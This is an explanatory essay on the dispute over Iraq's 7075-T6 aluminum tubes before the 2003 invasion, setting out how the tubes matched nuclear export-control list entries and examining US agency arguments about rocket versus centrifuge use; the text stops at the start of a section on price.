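# Iraq's Aluminum Tubes and Disputes over Whether an Item Matches a Controlled List Entry

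## The tubes, the buyers and the two possible uses

Between early 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, US intelligence agencies argued over what Iraq meant to do with a large order of high-strength aluminum tubes. Most thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. A minority thought they were for small artillery rockets, as did the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs around the world. The tubes became the main evidence for the claim that Saddam Hussein had restarted a nuclear weapons program, and Bush administration officials relied on that claim in making the case for war.

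Everyone in the dispute agreed on the metal and size of the tubes. The tubes were dual-use, meaning they had both a controlled use and ordinary civilian or conventional military uses, and they fell within the measurable limits on a list of goods that Iraq could not freely import. But no one could tell from those limits what the tubes were for. The same problem can arise wherever a control list uses a measurable property as a stand-in for a purpose. It now affects the chips and servers that run artificial intelligence, which US export rules sort partly by computing performance and partly by what the maker designed or marketed them for.

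### The item

Each tube was 900 mm long, about the length of a baseball bat, and weighed about two kilograms. The outer diameter was 81 mm and the inner diameter was 74.4 mm, so the wall was 3.3 mm thick.

The tubes were made of 7075-T6, an aluminum alloy (7075) hardened by heat treatment (T6). In *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*, the former weapons inspector David Albright (2003) describes alloys of this family as very strong and hard, difficult to weld and prone to corrosion from moisture. Few aluminum companies have presses that can form tubes from them. Iraq also wanted the tubes anodized, or given a protective layer of oxide. In its *Nuclear* chapter (2004), the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for Iraqi weapons programs after the invasion, links this concern about corrosion to uncoated tubes that Iraq had bought from Germany in the 1980s and that had corroded in outdoor storage.

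### Two uses for a strong, light cylinder

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, but a bomb needs the lighter and much rarer uranium-235. A gas centrifuge separates the two by spinning a gaseous compound of uranium inside a rotor, a thin-walled tube that is closed at each end and turns at high speed inside a casing. MID's *Iraq Procuring Possible Nuclear-Related Gas Centrifuge Equipment* (2001), a supplement to the US Defense Intelligence Agency's Military Intelligence Digest, explains that the spin forces the gas into a thin layer along the rotor wall, where the heavier molecules move slightly closer to the wall than the lighter ones. One centrifuge separates very little, so a plant connects many of them by pipes into a cascade. The supplement estimates that making enough material for one or two weapons a year would typically take several thousand centrifuges running nearly full time.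 The spin also puts an outward load on the rotor wall, and the load is greater for a heavier wall, so designers look for a material that is strong for its weight.

The motor tube of a small solid-fuel rocket is the combustion chamber and also much of the rocket's body. Propellant burns inside it, and the hot gas escapes through a nozzle at the rear, which drives the rocket forward. The wall must withstand the pressure of the gas, and it must be light because the rocket has to carry it. The Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002), a technical note since declassified, contrasts this with a centrifuge rotor, where the stress comes from the speed of rotation instead of internal pressure. The two cylinders therefore need similar metal for different reasons, and 7075-T6 is a plausible candidate for either.

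Iraq already had a rocket of the right size, the Nasser 81, an 81 mm artillery rocket with a nominal range of 9.5 km. Iraqi engineers had copied it from the Medusa, an Italian air-to-ground rocket. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the project began in about 1984, when an Iraqi army aviation officer argued that importing the Italian rockets cost too much. A complete rocket weighed about 8.5 kg, including about 1.8 kg for the finished motor tube. In 1996 inspectors at the Nasser factory in Baghdad found more than 66,000 tubes of 7075-T6 aluminum with the same dimensions as those in the later order, and Iraq declared them as rocket parts. The Department of Energy knew of this precedent and gave it considerable weight. It showed that the rocket explanation predated the dispute, though it did not prove what Iraq would do with a new batch.

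### Iraq under inspection

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required the country to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council kept economic sanctions in place and sent inspectors to check that Iraq complied. The IAEA handled nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission, handled the rest. Under these rules, Iraq could not import high-strength aluminum tubing on its own for any purpose.

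The inspectors soon found that Western intelligence had badly underestimated Iraq. In November 1990 the US agencies had judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), from a presidential commission's review of the agencies' record on Iraq, describes their surprise after the war at how broad the program was and how much closer Iraq had been to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. By early 1991 the program employed several thousand people. It had a single centrifuge running on a test stand and was starting up a plant that used a different enrichment method, based on magnets. Iraq at first hid most of this. It made fuller disclosures only after 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had directed the program, defected and the inspectors obtained a large store of documents and equipment.

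Inspections stopped in late 1998, after Saddam Hussein had prevented the inspectors from doing their work, and did not resume until November 2002. For the first year and a half of the argument about the tubes, nobody could inspect an Iraqi factory. The agencies had very little information, and they remembered missing Iraq's nuclear program once before. They expected Iraq to use the absence of inspectors to restart the program, though as late as December 2000 they jointly reported that it did not appear to have taken major steps to do so. The first reports of the tubes reached them in March 2001, and the WMD Commission regards that discovery as the turning point in their view of the program.

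### The order and the seizure

The order began with the Military Industrialization Commission, the Iraqi state organization that made and bought arms. Albright, who interviewed several of the people involved, found that the commission secretly hired a Baghdad trader in 2000 to obtain 60,000 tubes at about $15 each, or $900,000 in all. The trader turned to companies in Jordan. One of them, the Atlantic Trading and Communications Corporation in Amman, belonged to Bashir Ibrahim, an Iraqi who had worked for the commission for twenty years before he retired and left Iraq.

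Ibrahim's search led to an Australian firm, International Aluminum Supply, and through it to its Chinese partner, Kam Kiu, a manufacturer with a plant near Hong Kong. Ibrahim remembered telephoning the Australian firm, but its head, Garry Cordukes, remembered his staff finding the request on an aluminum trade website. Kam Kiu did not make tubes with the 81 mm diameter the buyers wanted. Cordukes sent samples of 70 mm, a standard size for NATO rockets, but the buyers insisted on 81 mm and Kam Kiu agreed. It then had trouble with the chromate coating they had specified and used a more common type of anodizing. By May 2001 it had made only about 2,000 of the 60,000 tubes.

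In April or early May, an Australian defense official told Cordukes that the tubes might be sent on from Jordan to Iraq for some military purpose, and at a second meeting asked for a sample. Cordukes brought one or two tubes back from China and handed them over at Sydney airport. He heard nothing more, and Kam Kiu shipped the first container. Its shipping document was dated 26 May 2001 and listed Hong Kong as the port.

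Two or three days after the container left the plant, a Chinese government official telephoned the plant's director to say that the United States objected to the order and would do whatever was necessary to keep the tubes from reaching Jordan. Cordukes understood from the plant's managers that this could include military action. Kam Kiu stopped production. It could not call back the container, but it withheld the original bill of lading, which was needed to claim the goods on arrival. When Cordukes asked what the tubes were for, Ibrahim said a Canadian company would machine them into flanges and pulleys for cars, and a letter from that company arrived to confirm it. Two years later, Albright telephoned the man who had signed the letter and reached Ibrahim.

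Jordanian authorities seized the container in June 2001, with CIA officers present. Participants have given figures from 2,000 to 3,000 for the number of tubes in it. US agencies now had samples to examine as well as a specification.

Iraq kept trying to buy tubes. Another Iraqi trading company took over the contract, and Iraq sent further requests to foreign suppliers, some with tighter tolerances (smaller permitted deviations from the stated dimensions). In early 2002 the head of the Military Industrialization Commission, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, was seeking two shipments of high-strength aluminum, probably samples, through an Iraqi procurement firm in Syria. By late August 2002, US intelligence put the total Iraq was seeking at 114,000 tubes. The Iraq Survey Group confirmed from captured documents that Iraq was still in talks with another supplier, the Syrian-based Awad Amora Company, when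 the war started.

### The parties to the dispute

Six bodies matter most in what followed.

- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) held from the spring of 2001 that the tubes were most likely for centrifuges, and it led that side throughout.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the Pentagon and the armed forces, agreed with the CIA.
- The National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC), the US Army's experts on conventional ground weapons, judged the tubes a poor choice for rocket bodies, which gave the CIA more confidence in its own view.
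- The Department of Energy, home of the national laboratories and of most of the US government's expertise on nuclear matters, thought rockets the likelier use.
- The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) accepted the Energy Department's technical judgment and also favored rockets.
- The IAEA, whose inspectors had seen thousands of such tubes in Iraq during the 1990s, came down on the side of rockets as well.

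The two camps were closer than this list suggests. Both accepted that the tubes could work in a centrifuge if modified, and neither the CIA nor NGIC ruled out rockets. They disagreed about how likely each use was. Much of that nuance was missing from public statements. On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told CNN that the tubes were really suited only to nuclear weapons programs, which was a stronger claim than the technical evidence supported.

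### Timeline

- 1996: Iraq declares more than 66,000 rocket tubes of the same alloy and dimensions.
- Late 1998: UN and IAEA inspections in Iraq end.
- 2000: The Military Industrialization Commission sets out to buy 60,000 tubes.
- March 2001: US agencies learn that Iraq is seeking them.
- April 2001: The CIA and the Energy Department issue conflicting assessments a day apart.
- June 2001: Jordan seizes the first shipment.
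- September 2002: The tubes become public through the *New York Times* and statements by administration officials.
- October 2002: A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the US agencies' joint assessment, adopts the centrifuge view. The Energy Department and INR dissent.
- November 2002: Inspectors return to Iraq.
- 5 February 2003: Secretary of State Colin Powell cites the tubes before the UN Security Council.
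- 7 March 2003: Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, tells the Council that his inspectors have found no evidence of any intended use except rockets.
- 20 March 2003: The US-led invasion begins.

The tubes turned out to be for rockets.

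## What it means for an item to match a list entry

Iraq wanted the tubes for rockets, but ordering them still broke the rules because governments write control lists mainly around what an item is and only partly around its intended use. A list entry is one item description on such a list, and classification is the decision whether a given item falls under it. Officials who must classify an item and then decide whether to allow its export may face three separate questions.

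- Does the item meet the measured criteria? These are the parts of an entry that someone can check on the item itself, such as diameter or strength (or, in the US rules for AI chips, computing performance). The evidence is the object, and it makes no difference who is buying.
- Did someone design or prepare it for the listed use? Some entries contain this design criterion and others do not. The evidence is drawings, test records and any features that make sense for one purpose and not for another.
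- What will this buyer do with it? This is the end use. The evidence is about the buyer: its factories, its other purchases, its past programs and whatever anyone can learn of its plans.

An item can pass any one of these tests and fail another. A rotor in a plant run by Urenco, the European enrichment consortium, was designed to enrich uranium and does so, but for reactor fuel and under international inspection, which no rule forbids. If a buyer orders rocket tubes and cuts them down into rotors, the design is ordinary but the end use is forbidden. The Department of Energy raised this as one possibility for Iraq's tubes, though not the most likely one.

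Some real centrifuge rotors even fail the size criterion. Gernot Zippe, a centrifuge pioneer whose designs came up throughout the dispute, built laboratory machines around 1960. The Senate Intelligence Committee's review of prewar intelligence on Iraq includes a CIA chart that lists the outside diameter of his rotors as 74.2 to 81.9 mm. Control lists usually set the minimum at 75 mm, so his smallest rotors would fall outside it, even though he clearly designed them for centrifuges.

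### The dual-use entry

The relevant lists come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. The IAEA publishes the group's guidelines in two parts, under the document number INFCIRC/254. Part 1 covers nuclear material and equipment made for nuclear work. It is called the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for IAEA inspections in the receiving country. Part 2 covers dual-use goods.

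The version of Part 2 in force when Iraq placed its order dates from March 2000. South Africa copied it word for word into law in the Department of Trade and Industry's *Declaration of Certain Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials and Related Technology Items* (2002). Entry 2.C.1 covers aluminum alloys that are "capable of an ultimate tensile strength of 460 MPa or more" at 20 °C and come as a tube or solid cylinder with an outside diameter of more than 75 mm. Ultimate tensile strength is the greatest pulling force per unit of cross-sectional area that a metal can take before it breaks. 460 megapascals (MPa) is about 67,000 pounds per square inch.

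Iraq's tubes were 81 mm in diameter, above the entry's 75 mm threshold. They also met the 460 MPa threshold for ultimate strength. A chart by NGIC, the Army's ground weapons center, compares the tubes with American rocket motors and lists a yield strength of 483 MPa, apparently for a US motor tube of the same 7075-T6 alloy. Yield strength is the stress at which metal begins to deform permanently. Ultimate strength cannot be lower than that, so the alloy's must be above 460 MPa. The Senate committee likewise treated any tube of this alloy family wider than 75 mm as controlled.

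The entry does not limit wall thickness or length, specify tolerances, or mention centrifuges. The suppliers knew that listed items could have innocent uses. Elsewhere in the same list, they exempted robots designed for jobs such as spray-painting cars, tungsten parts designed as weights, and magnets designed for medical imaging machines, but they wrote no such exemption for aluminum tubes in rockets or aircraft. An official who classifies a tube under 2.C.1 therefore has no reason to ask what it is for.

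A government considers end use after it has matched an item to an entry, when it decides whether to license the export. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States* (2003) reproduces the suppliers' guidelines for this decision at the front of Part 2, in a version revised in May 2003. The revision did not change the aluminum entry. Under the guidelines, a government should consider, among other things, whether the item suits its stated use, whether that use suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has a record of clandestine procurement. It should also obtain a written statement of the use and the place of use, and an assurance that the goods will not go into a nuclear explosive or an uninspected nuclear plant. The letter about car flanges and pulleys that reached the Australian supplier was a statement of this kind. Nobody should have believed it, but its falsehood did not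 show whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges.

### What "capable of" adds

The words "capable of" extend the entry to tubes that would reach 460 MPa only after heat treatment. Alloy 7075 gets most of its strength from this treatment. A manufacturer heats the metal, cools it quickly and then warms it again for some hours, so that tiny particles form inside it and strengthen it. The label T6 means that the metal has been treated this way. Before treatment, the alloy is less than half as strong and well under 460 MPa. Without those words, a supplier could sell soft tubes that were below the limit when shipped, and the buyer could harden them in a furnace.

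The suppliers added a technical note to stop this. Under the note, the phrase "encompasses aluminium alloys before or after heat treatment", so the test is the strength the alloy can reach. The entries for titanium and maraging steel, a very strong nickel steel that centrifuge builders also use, have the same wording and a similar note.

This made no difference in Iraq's case, because the tubes had already been treated, but it means that an official cannot always apply a measured criterion by measurement alone. An inspector who pulls a soft sample apart and finds it weak must also know which alloy it is and how strong it could become before he can rule out the entry. The Serbian Customs Administration (2020), in a handbook for field officers, warns that control lists seldom name alloys and that the many naming systems make it hard to classify a shipment even when the paperwork identifies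 the metal correctly. Classification by measured criteria can therefore require expertise in aluminum, but it does not require knowledge of Iraq.

### The rotor-tube entry

Part 1 has a much more specific entry, 5.1.1(b), for the rotor tubes of gas centrifuges. The same text appears in Annex II of the IAEA's 1997 Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), a template for agreements in which states promise to tell inspectors more about their nuclear activities. It also appears in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.6/Part 1* (2003), which came out two months after the invasion. The wording was the same before and after the dispute, so it is a safe guide to the standard that applied during it.

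The entry covers "especially designed or prepared thin-walled cylinders" with a wall of 12 mm or less and a diameter between 75 and 400 mm. They must be made of maraging steel, strong fiber composites, or aluminum alloys capable of the same 460 MPa. The table compares Iraq's tubes and the motor tube of the Hydra 70, a standard American rocket, with each limit in the two entries.

| Requirement | Iraq's tubes | Hydra 70 motor tube |
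|---|---|---|
| Aluminum alloy capable of 460 MPa (both entries) | Yes, 7075-T6 | Yes, 7075-T6 |
| Outside diameter above 75 mm (dual-use entry) | Yes, 81 mm | No, 70 mm |
| Wall of 12 mm or less (rotor-tube entry) | Yes, 3.3 mm | Yes, 1.8 mm |
| Diameter of 75 to 400 mm (rotor-tube entry) | Yes, 81 mm outside | No, 70 mm outside |
| Especially designed or prepared as a rotor tube (rotor-tube entry) | Disputed | No |

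The tubes also met the numerical limits in the rotor-tube entry if measured by outside diameter. The entry gives only "a diameter", without specifying inside or outside. Iraq's tubes had an inside diameter of 74.4 mm, which would miss the lower limit by 0.6 mm. A lawyer could argue for the inside measurement because the suppliers specified inside diameter in the dual-use entries for composite tubes and for the bellows that join rotor sections. But tube size is ordinarily described by outside diameter, and the dual-use entry covered these tubes on any reading. If outside diameter is used, only the design criterion remained open.

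It is hard to tell whether a bare tube was "especially designed or prepared" for a centrifuge. The suppliers gave no general definition of the phrase, but they sometimes explained it by function. For reactor fuel plants, for example, it covers equipment that normally touches or controls the flow of nuclear material. For centrifuges, they described features that distinguish uranium machines from others, such as a disc-shaped baffle inside the rotor and a fixed set of tubes with at least three channels for feeding and extracting the gas. A plain cylinder has none of these parts, so the remaining evidence is its dimensions, tolerances and finish, along with any drawings that can be obtained.

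Kam Kiu, the Chinese manufacturer, made the tubes to order and had no purpose of its own in mind. If anyone designed them for a particular use, it was the Iraqi engineers who wrote the specification. With made-to-order goods, then, evidence about design and evidence about end use tend to point to the same people, which helps explain why the agencies so often argued about both at once. But an item's end use can still differ from the use it was designed for, and the word "prepared" in the entry covers that case. Every agency agreed that the tubes would need modification before they could serve in a centrifuge program. If Iraq had turned one into a rotor on a lathe, that tube would have matched the entry from then on, whatever the specification had said.

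The IAEA's *1998 Protocol Addl to Safeguards Agreement Annexes* (1998) suggests why there are two entries for much the same object. Under the Additional Protocol, a state must declare any manufacture of centrifuge rotor tubes, as defined in entry 5.1.1(b). Without the design criterion in that definition, states would also have to declare the manufacture of any strong aluminum tubes of the right size, even those made for rockets or aircraft. But a state could try to evade the definition by calling its rotors rocket tubes. The dual-use entry guards against that because it covers the metal under any name. The suppliers handled power supplies for centrifuge motors in the same way. Units designed for centrifuges are in Part 1, and similar units that merely reach certain frequencies and power levels are in Part 2.

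### Seventy millimeters and eighty-one

The Hydra 70 rocket shows how little the 75 mm threshold reveals about a tube's purpose. Its Mark 66 motor uses 7075-T6 aluminum. The American engineers who work on the motor said that the versions made in thirteen other countries use it too, and that high-strength aluminum is the usual choice worldwide for low-cost rockets. Yet neither entry covers the Hydra 70's tube, because it is only 70 mm wide.

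Italy's Medusa, the rocket that Iraq was copying, uses tubes of the same alloy with a diameter of 81 mm, and Switzerland produces a version of it. Those tubes exceed the list entry's diameter threshold because Italy and Switzerland chose a wider rocket than the United States did. No one infers from this that their purpose was more nuclear than the United States'.

If Iraq's buyers had accepted the first samples, at 70 mm, the order would have fallen outside both entries, although an international arms embargo would still have barred Iraq from importing rocket parts. In hindsight, they clearly insisted on 81 mm because a 70 mm tube does not fit an 81 mm rocket, but that choice put the tubes 6 mm over a limit that suppliers had set with centrifuges in mind.

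The 75 mm threshold has a technical basis. In Part 1 the suppliers describe the normal gas centrifuge as a thin-walled cylinder between 75 and 400 mm in diameter, so the threshold covers most rotors and excludes a good deal of ordinary tubing. It is still a proxy and produces errors in both directions, covering the Medusa's motor tube and excluding Zippe's smallest rotor. Its advantage is that two officials can apply it independently to the same tube and get the same answer.

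### The UN prohibition

The suppliers' guidelines list items that governments should be careful about selling, but Iraq was under stricter rules. After the 1991 war, the Security Council set out Iraq's obligations in resolutions 687 and 707, and the IAEA drew up a plan for monitoring Iraq's nuclear activities. Annex III of that plan listed items with nuclear uses, including high-strength aluminum tubes wider than 75 mm.

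Albright explains that Iraq could hold such tubes only if it imported them through the UN, used them for civilian or other permitted purposes, and let inspectors monitor them. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Suspected WMD-Related Dual-Use Goods and Procurement Transactions*, the UN Sanctions Committee had to review any dual-use goods that Iraq requested before a supplier could export them. Purpose was only one of several conditions, and Iraq had bypassed the procedure altogether, so a secret purchase was unlawful even if every tube went into a short-range rocket.

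The Energy Department reached this conclusion within weeks of the first reports. In an April 2001 paper quoted by the Senate committee, the department's analysts judged that the tubes were more likely for something other than centrifuges, and also wrote that delivery to Iraq would be prohibited "regardless of end use". The analysts saw no tension between these judgments, which answered different questions.

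Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that the tubes appeared to be consistent with rockets. UN News' *IAEA chief* quotes him as saying that, "unless modified", they "would not be suitable for manufacturing centrifuges". His inspectors were still investigating, but he considered it already clear that resolution 687 prohibited the attempt to buy the tubes, according to Scoop's record of the meeting, *Security Council Briefed By Chief UN Weapons Experts On First 60 Days*. He could be sure of this before the inspectors finished because the violation did not depend on what the tubes were for.

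This also means that authorities could stop the shipment without settling whether the tubes were meant for centrifuges. When Jordan seized the container in June 2001, the alloy, the diameter and the Iraqi buyer were sufficient grounds. The tubes' end use had to be established only to support the further claim that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program.

### From "usable in" to "meant for"

In practice, people kept treating the reason for the control as evidence of why Iraq ordered the tubes. Governments control these tubes because they can be used in centrifuges, and the same reason applies to the tubes in an Italian rocket. Concluding that Iraq meant its tubes for centrifuges requires evidence about Iraq, which the list entry does not contain.

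An early example is a CIA assessment of 14 June 2001, also in the Senate committee's report. The assessment described the tubes first as "controlled items under the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Chinese export laws", then as suitable for centrifuge rotors, and then as possible rocket bodies, which it called "less likely". It gave no reason for ranking rotors above rockets. A busy reader who sees the controls mentioned just before the centrifuges will probably take the controls as evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges.

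The British government was at first more careful. In its public dossier on Iraq's weapons, dated 24 September 2002, it reported that Iraq had tried covertly to buy 60,000 or more specialized aluminum tubes, and that the metal was subject to export controls because of its potential use in gas centrifuges. It added that there was no definitive intelligence that the metal was destined for a nuclear program. When Tony Blair, the prime minister, presented the dossier to the House of Commons the same day, he mentioned the covert attempt and the strict controls, again giving centrifuges as the reason for them, but left out the caveat. He also listed the tubes among purchases he offered as evidence of Iraq's nuclear ambitions. What he told the House about the tubes was accurate, but without the caveat, he was using the export controls in place of the intelligence about end use that his government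 had just admitted it did not have.

The error is easy to see in terms of probability. A piece of evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely to turn up under the first than under the second. Suppose an analyst already knows that a tube is 7075-T6 and 81 mm across. The dual-use entry then covers it for certain if Iraq is building centrifuges, and it covers it for certain if Iraq is building rockets:

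P(listed | centrifuges, alloy, diameter) = P(listed | rockets, alloy, diameter) = 1

If an analyst already knows a tube's alloy and diameter, learning that it is on a control list should not change the analyst's opinion of what it is for. The listing follows from those properties, so it is equally likely whether the tube is meant for centrifuges or rockets. The alloy and diameter may themselves be evidence of the tube's purpose, and the agencies disagreed about how strong that evidence was. But anyone who treated the listing as further evidence was counting the same properties twice.

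### Whether a match without a forbidden purpose matters

Iraq violated the rules by ordering tubes of a controlled size through an unauthorized channel. The tubes were parts for a short-range rocket that inspectors had known about for years. If matching a list entry does not show what an item is for, the violation could seem like a technicality.

The Energy Department thought the tubes were for rockets, but in its September 2002 note it repeated that Iraq had to declare any stock of such tubes, including new purchases, and submit it to UN and IAEA monitoring whatever the end use, because Iraq could modify the tubes for use as rotors. A buyer's purpose can change after delivery, and inspectors who know how many tubes there are, and where, have some chance of noticing. Export declarations under the Additional Protocol follow the same logic, and neither requirement implies that anyone is building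 a bomb. Under the IAEA's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999), which also covers other members of the European Union, a state that ships an Annex II item abroad reports what it is, how many there are and where the recipient intends to use them.

Monitoring takes resources, and most of the items it covers will be harmless. In 1996 it covered the tubes at the Nasser factory, which remained from a stock of 160,000 in 1989. The IAEA did not test the metal at the time. Its inspectors reasoned that Iraq was unlikely to declare the tubes as restricted material, and accept controls on them, if they were something else. The IAEA tested the tubes after the dispute became public in 2002 and found that they were 7075-T6 aluminum, as Iraq had declared.

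Those records later became some of the best evidence in the case. In April 2001 the Energy Department's analysts suspected that the tubes were for a conventional weapon, but admitted that they could not name one in Iraq that precisely matched them. By 9 May they could, because they had found the IAEA's account of the Nasser factory, its 81 mm tubes and the rockets Iraq made from them. They had that account because Iraq had once been obliged to declare a stock of rocket parts.

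## The argument that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets

After the Energy Department's discovery, the CIA and NGIC continued to argue until the invasion that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets, which left centrifuges as the likely use. In an assessment on 2 July 2001, the CIA wrote that the tubes' specifications "far exceed any known conventional weapons application", and it included 81 mm rockets among those applications. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) quotes the assessment.

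A fuller version came in November 2001, when an NGIC analyst and a nuclear analyst from the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote the MID supplement. They set out in a separate box why they thought conventional military uses unlikely. The NIE of October 2002 took up the argument and extended it, and Colin Powell carried it to the Security Council four months later. Put together, the case had five premises:

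1. The alloy was stronger and more expensive than a rocket needs.
2. The wall was too thick, which also made the tube too heavy.
3. The tolerances were far tighter than a rocket needs.
4. Iraq was paying too much for rocket parts.
5. The coating and smooth finish would serve no purpose in a rocket.

Only the premise about tolerances had much truth in it.

### The rockets to compare

Testing these premises requires a rocket to compare the tubes with. Albright collected the dimensions of Iraq's earlier tubes, the Medusa rocket Iraq was copying, and the American Hydra 70.

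| | Alloy | Outside diameter | Wall | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq sought, 2000–2002 | 7075-T6 | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 900 mm |
| Tubes Iraq bought in the 1980s | 7075-T6 | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 900 mm, cut to 868 mm |
| Medusa motor tube | 7075-T6 | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 868 mm |
| Hydra 70 motor tube | 7075-T6 | 70 mm | 1.8 mm | 916 mm |

The new tubes differ from the Medusa's only in length, and Iraq's handling of its older tubes explains the difference. The older tubes also arrived 900 mm long, and Iraqi workers trimmed them to 868 mm and cut screw threads into them. Iraq held 160,000 of the older tubes in 1989 and had 66,737 of them left in 1996.

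### The alloy

In the MID supplement, NGIC's analyst accepted that 7075-T6 could be a suitable metal for small rocket motors, but by September 2002 NGIC was citing the metal, along with the tolerances, as a reason to think the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be motor cases. The NIE added that the alloy cost considerably more than other materials that were easier to get.

The Pentagon engineers who work on the Hydra 70's motor, the Mark 66, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that these statements about cost were "not correct at all". They said that aluminum is one of the cheapest materials for a motor case and that steel costs more to manufacture. Russian rockets use 7075-T6, as do the American, Italian and Swiss rockets already mentioned. NGIC eventually agreed, writing to the committee that lightweight rockets, such as those first developed for firing from aircraft, typically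 use this alloy because of its strength and weight. The Medusa is a lightweight rocket first developed for firing from aircraft.

The CIA thought Iraq would have chosen a cheaper 6000-series aluminum alloy if it had wanted the tubes for rockets. But 7075 aluminum is about 50 percent stronger. Albright puts its extra cost at about 30 percent, or roughly $3.50 on a $15 tube, which is a small part of the price of a finished rocket. The Medusa's tube was also already stressed nearly to the limit of its material, so copying its dimensions in a weaker alloy would have risked bursting the motor.

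The CIA had another reason for discounting Iraq's older tubes. The centrifuge analyst behind much of the agency's case told committee staff that the IAEA had tested the tubes at the Nasser factory and found no high-strength aluminum. If that were true, Iraq would have lied about its rockets in 1996, and the older tubes would have been a weak precedent for the new order. But the Energy Department and the IAEA both said he had misunderstood the tests. The inspectors had sampled tubes at the site other than the 81 mm ones to check for forbidden material.

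### The wall

NGIC objected that the tubes' 3.3 mm walls were roughly twice as thick as those of known small rocket motors. The comparison was fair for American rockets, since the Hydra 70's wall is 1.8 mm thick and the older Mark 40's is 1.83 mm. Iraq's tube contains about twice as much metal as the Hydra 70's.

But nobody can say whether a wall is too thick without knowing the motor. Gas pressure stretches a tube around its circumference and tends to split it lengthwise. For a thin tube, engineers estimate this "hoop stress" as follows:

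hoop stress ≈ gas pressure × radius ÷ wall thickness

For a given radius and metal, a wall twice as thick can hold about twice the pressure. A rocket designer can therefore choose a lighter tube with a lower pressure or a heavier tube with a higher one. American practice reflects one such choice. The Italians chose a 3.3 mm wall for the Medusa, and Iraq copied their design.

Contractors working for the CIA made a similar mistake about pressure. Iraq had tested tubes under internal pressure, and the contractors thought the pressures were too high for rocket motors. Energy Department analysts replied that nobody had given the contractors the relevant data on rockets. They explained that pressures inside a rocket motor are very high and that manufacturers routinely test motor cases by filling them with liquid under pressure.

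The NIE's box presenting NGIC's view called the tubes' thickness and weight poor choices for a rocket motor. The same box mentioned that IAEA inspectors had found tubes of "apparently similar dimensions" in Iraq, which Iraq said were 7075-T6 tubes for the Nasser 81 rocket. If that was right, Iraq already made rockets with walls this thick, so the thickness could not count against the tubes' use in rockets.

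### The tolerances

The MID supplement called a tolerance of 0.1 mm along a 900 mm tube excessively tight for a rocket motor. A wall specified as 3.3 mm, for example, would have to measure between 3.2 and 3.4 mm everywhere on the tube. The supplement also considered this too tight for a launch tube, because a rocket's folding fins scrape the inside of the launcher as the rocket leaves.

In November 2002, NGIC produced a chart comparing Iraq's tubes with the two American motors, intended to show that Iraq had asked for far more precision than the US military does. The chart gave the older Mark 40 a wall tolerance of plus or minus 0.178 mm. The Mark 66's wall could be up to 0.1 mm too thick or 0.05 mm too thin. Iraq's wall tolerance of 0.1 mm was clearly tighter than the Mark 40's but close to the Mark 66's.

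More broadly, the Energy Department told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that NGIC's chart had left out 25 pages of detailed tolerances from the Mark 66 specifications. Iraq had not requested these tolerances for its own tubes, so a manufacturer could meet every Iraqi requirement and still produce a tube that failed the American specification. The department said that, with the missing pages included, the Mark 66 was more precisely made than the Iraqi tubes.

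CIA analysts consulted the Pentagon's rocket engineers in January 2003 and, as the engineers remembered it, gave them Iraq's specifications for wall thickness, straightness and surface finish. The engineers replied that Iraq's tubes were more precisely made than the American ones. This may not contradict the Energy Department, because a tube can be very precise in the few respects that a buyer specifies and ordinary in the rest. The engineers did not think the precision ruled out rockets. One told committee staff that "you could easily build rocket motors out of them" and that the rockets would fly straight, though they did not need such precision.

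NGIC's argument had some merit. The committee concluded that Iraq had asked for tighter tolerances than rocket makers typically do. According to Albright, the order placed in 2000 cut the permitted variation in wall thickness to a tenth of what Iraq had allowed in the 1980s. Even an analyst who knew the Nasser 81 well could reasonably have asked why the new tubes had to be made so much more precisely than the old ones.

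Tubes made more precisely than necessary would still work as rocket motors, unlike tubes with too weak an alloy or too thin a wall. Excess precision therefore counts against rocket use only if rocket builders seldom ask for more precision than they need. The evidence shows that they do so quite often, especially when copying someone else's design.

The Energy Department told the committee that average or poor engineers commonly over-specify tolerances when they reverse-engineer equipment, because they don't know the reasoning behind the design and cannot tell which dimensions matter. One of the Pentagon engineers agreed, saying that an engineer without the Americans' forty years of experience in making rockets would tend to err on the side of caution. When Iraqi technicians ordered precision parts abroad in the 1980s, they had often set tolerances too tight and specified them for dimensions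 that did not need any.

The extra precision may have been useful for rockets, although Powell's CIA briefers reportedly told him that it only added to the cost of the tubes. The US Navy had considered tighter tolerances for part of the Hydra 70's tube to make the rockets scatter less, but decided that spinning the rocket faster as it left the launcher would be cheaper and more effective. A Navy researcher told Albright that tighter tolerances would nonetheless improve accuracy, and Iraqi engineers later gave the IAEA this as one of their reasons for the extra precision.

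The CIA's centrifuge analyst also argued that the tolerances were so severe that almost every country Iraq approached had said it could not make the tubes. Committee staff asked him for the evidence, and he supplied six intelligence reports. Only one described a manufacturer saying that it could not meet the specifications, and it did not identify which specifications. Other manufacturers had made tubes that missed the tolerances, and in several cases Iraq had accepted them anyway. The CIA's contractors were probably right that the tolerances were much tighter than the industry standard for extruded tube, which is made by forcing hot metal through a die. But the Energy Department pointed out that ordinary products such as bicycle seat posts and aluminum cans have tolerances at least as tight as those Iraq wanted.

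### The price

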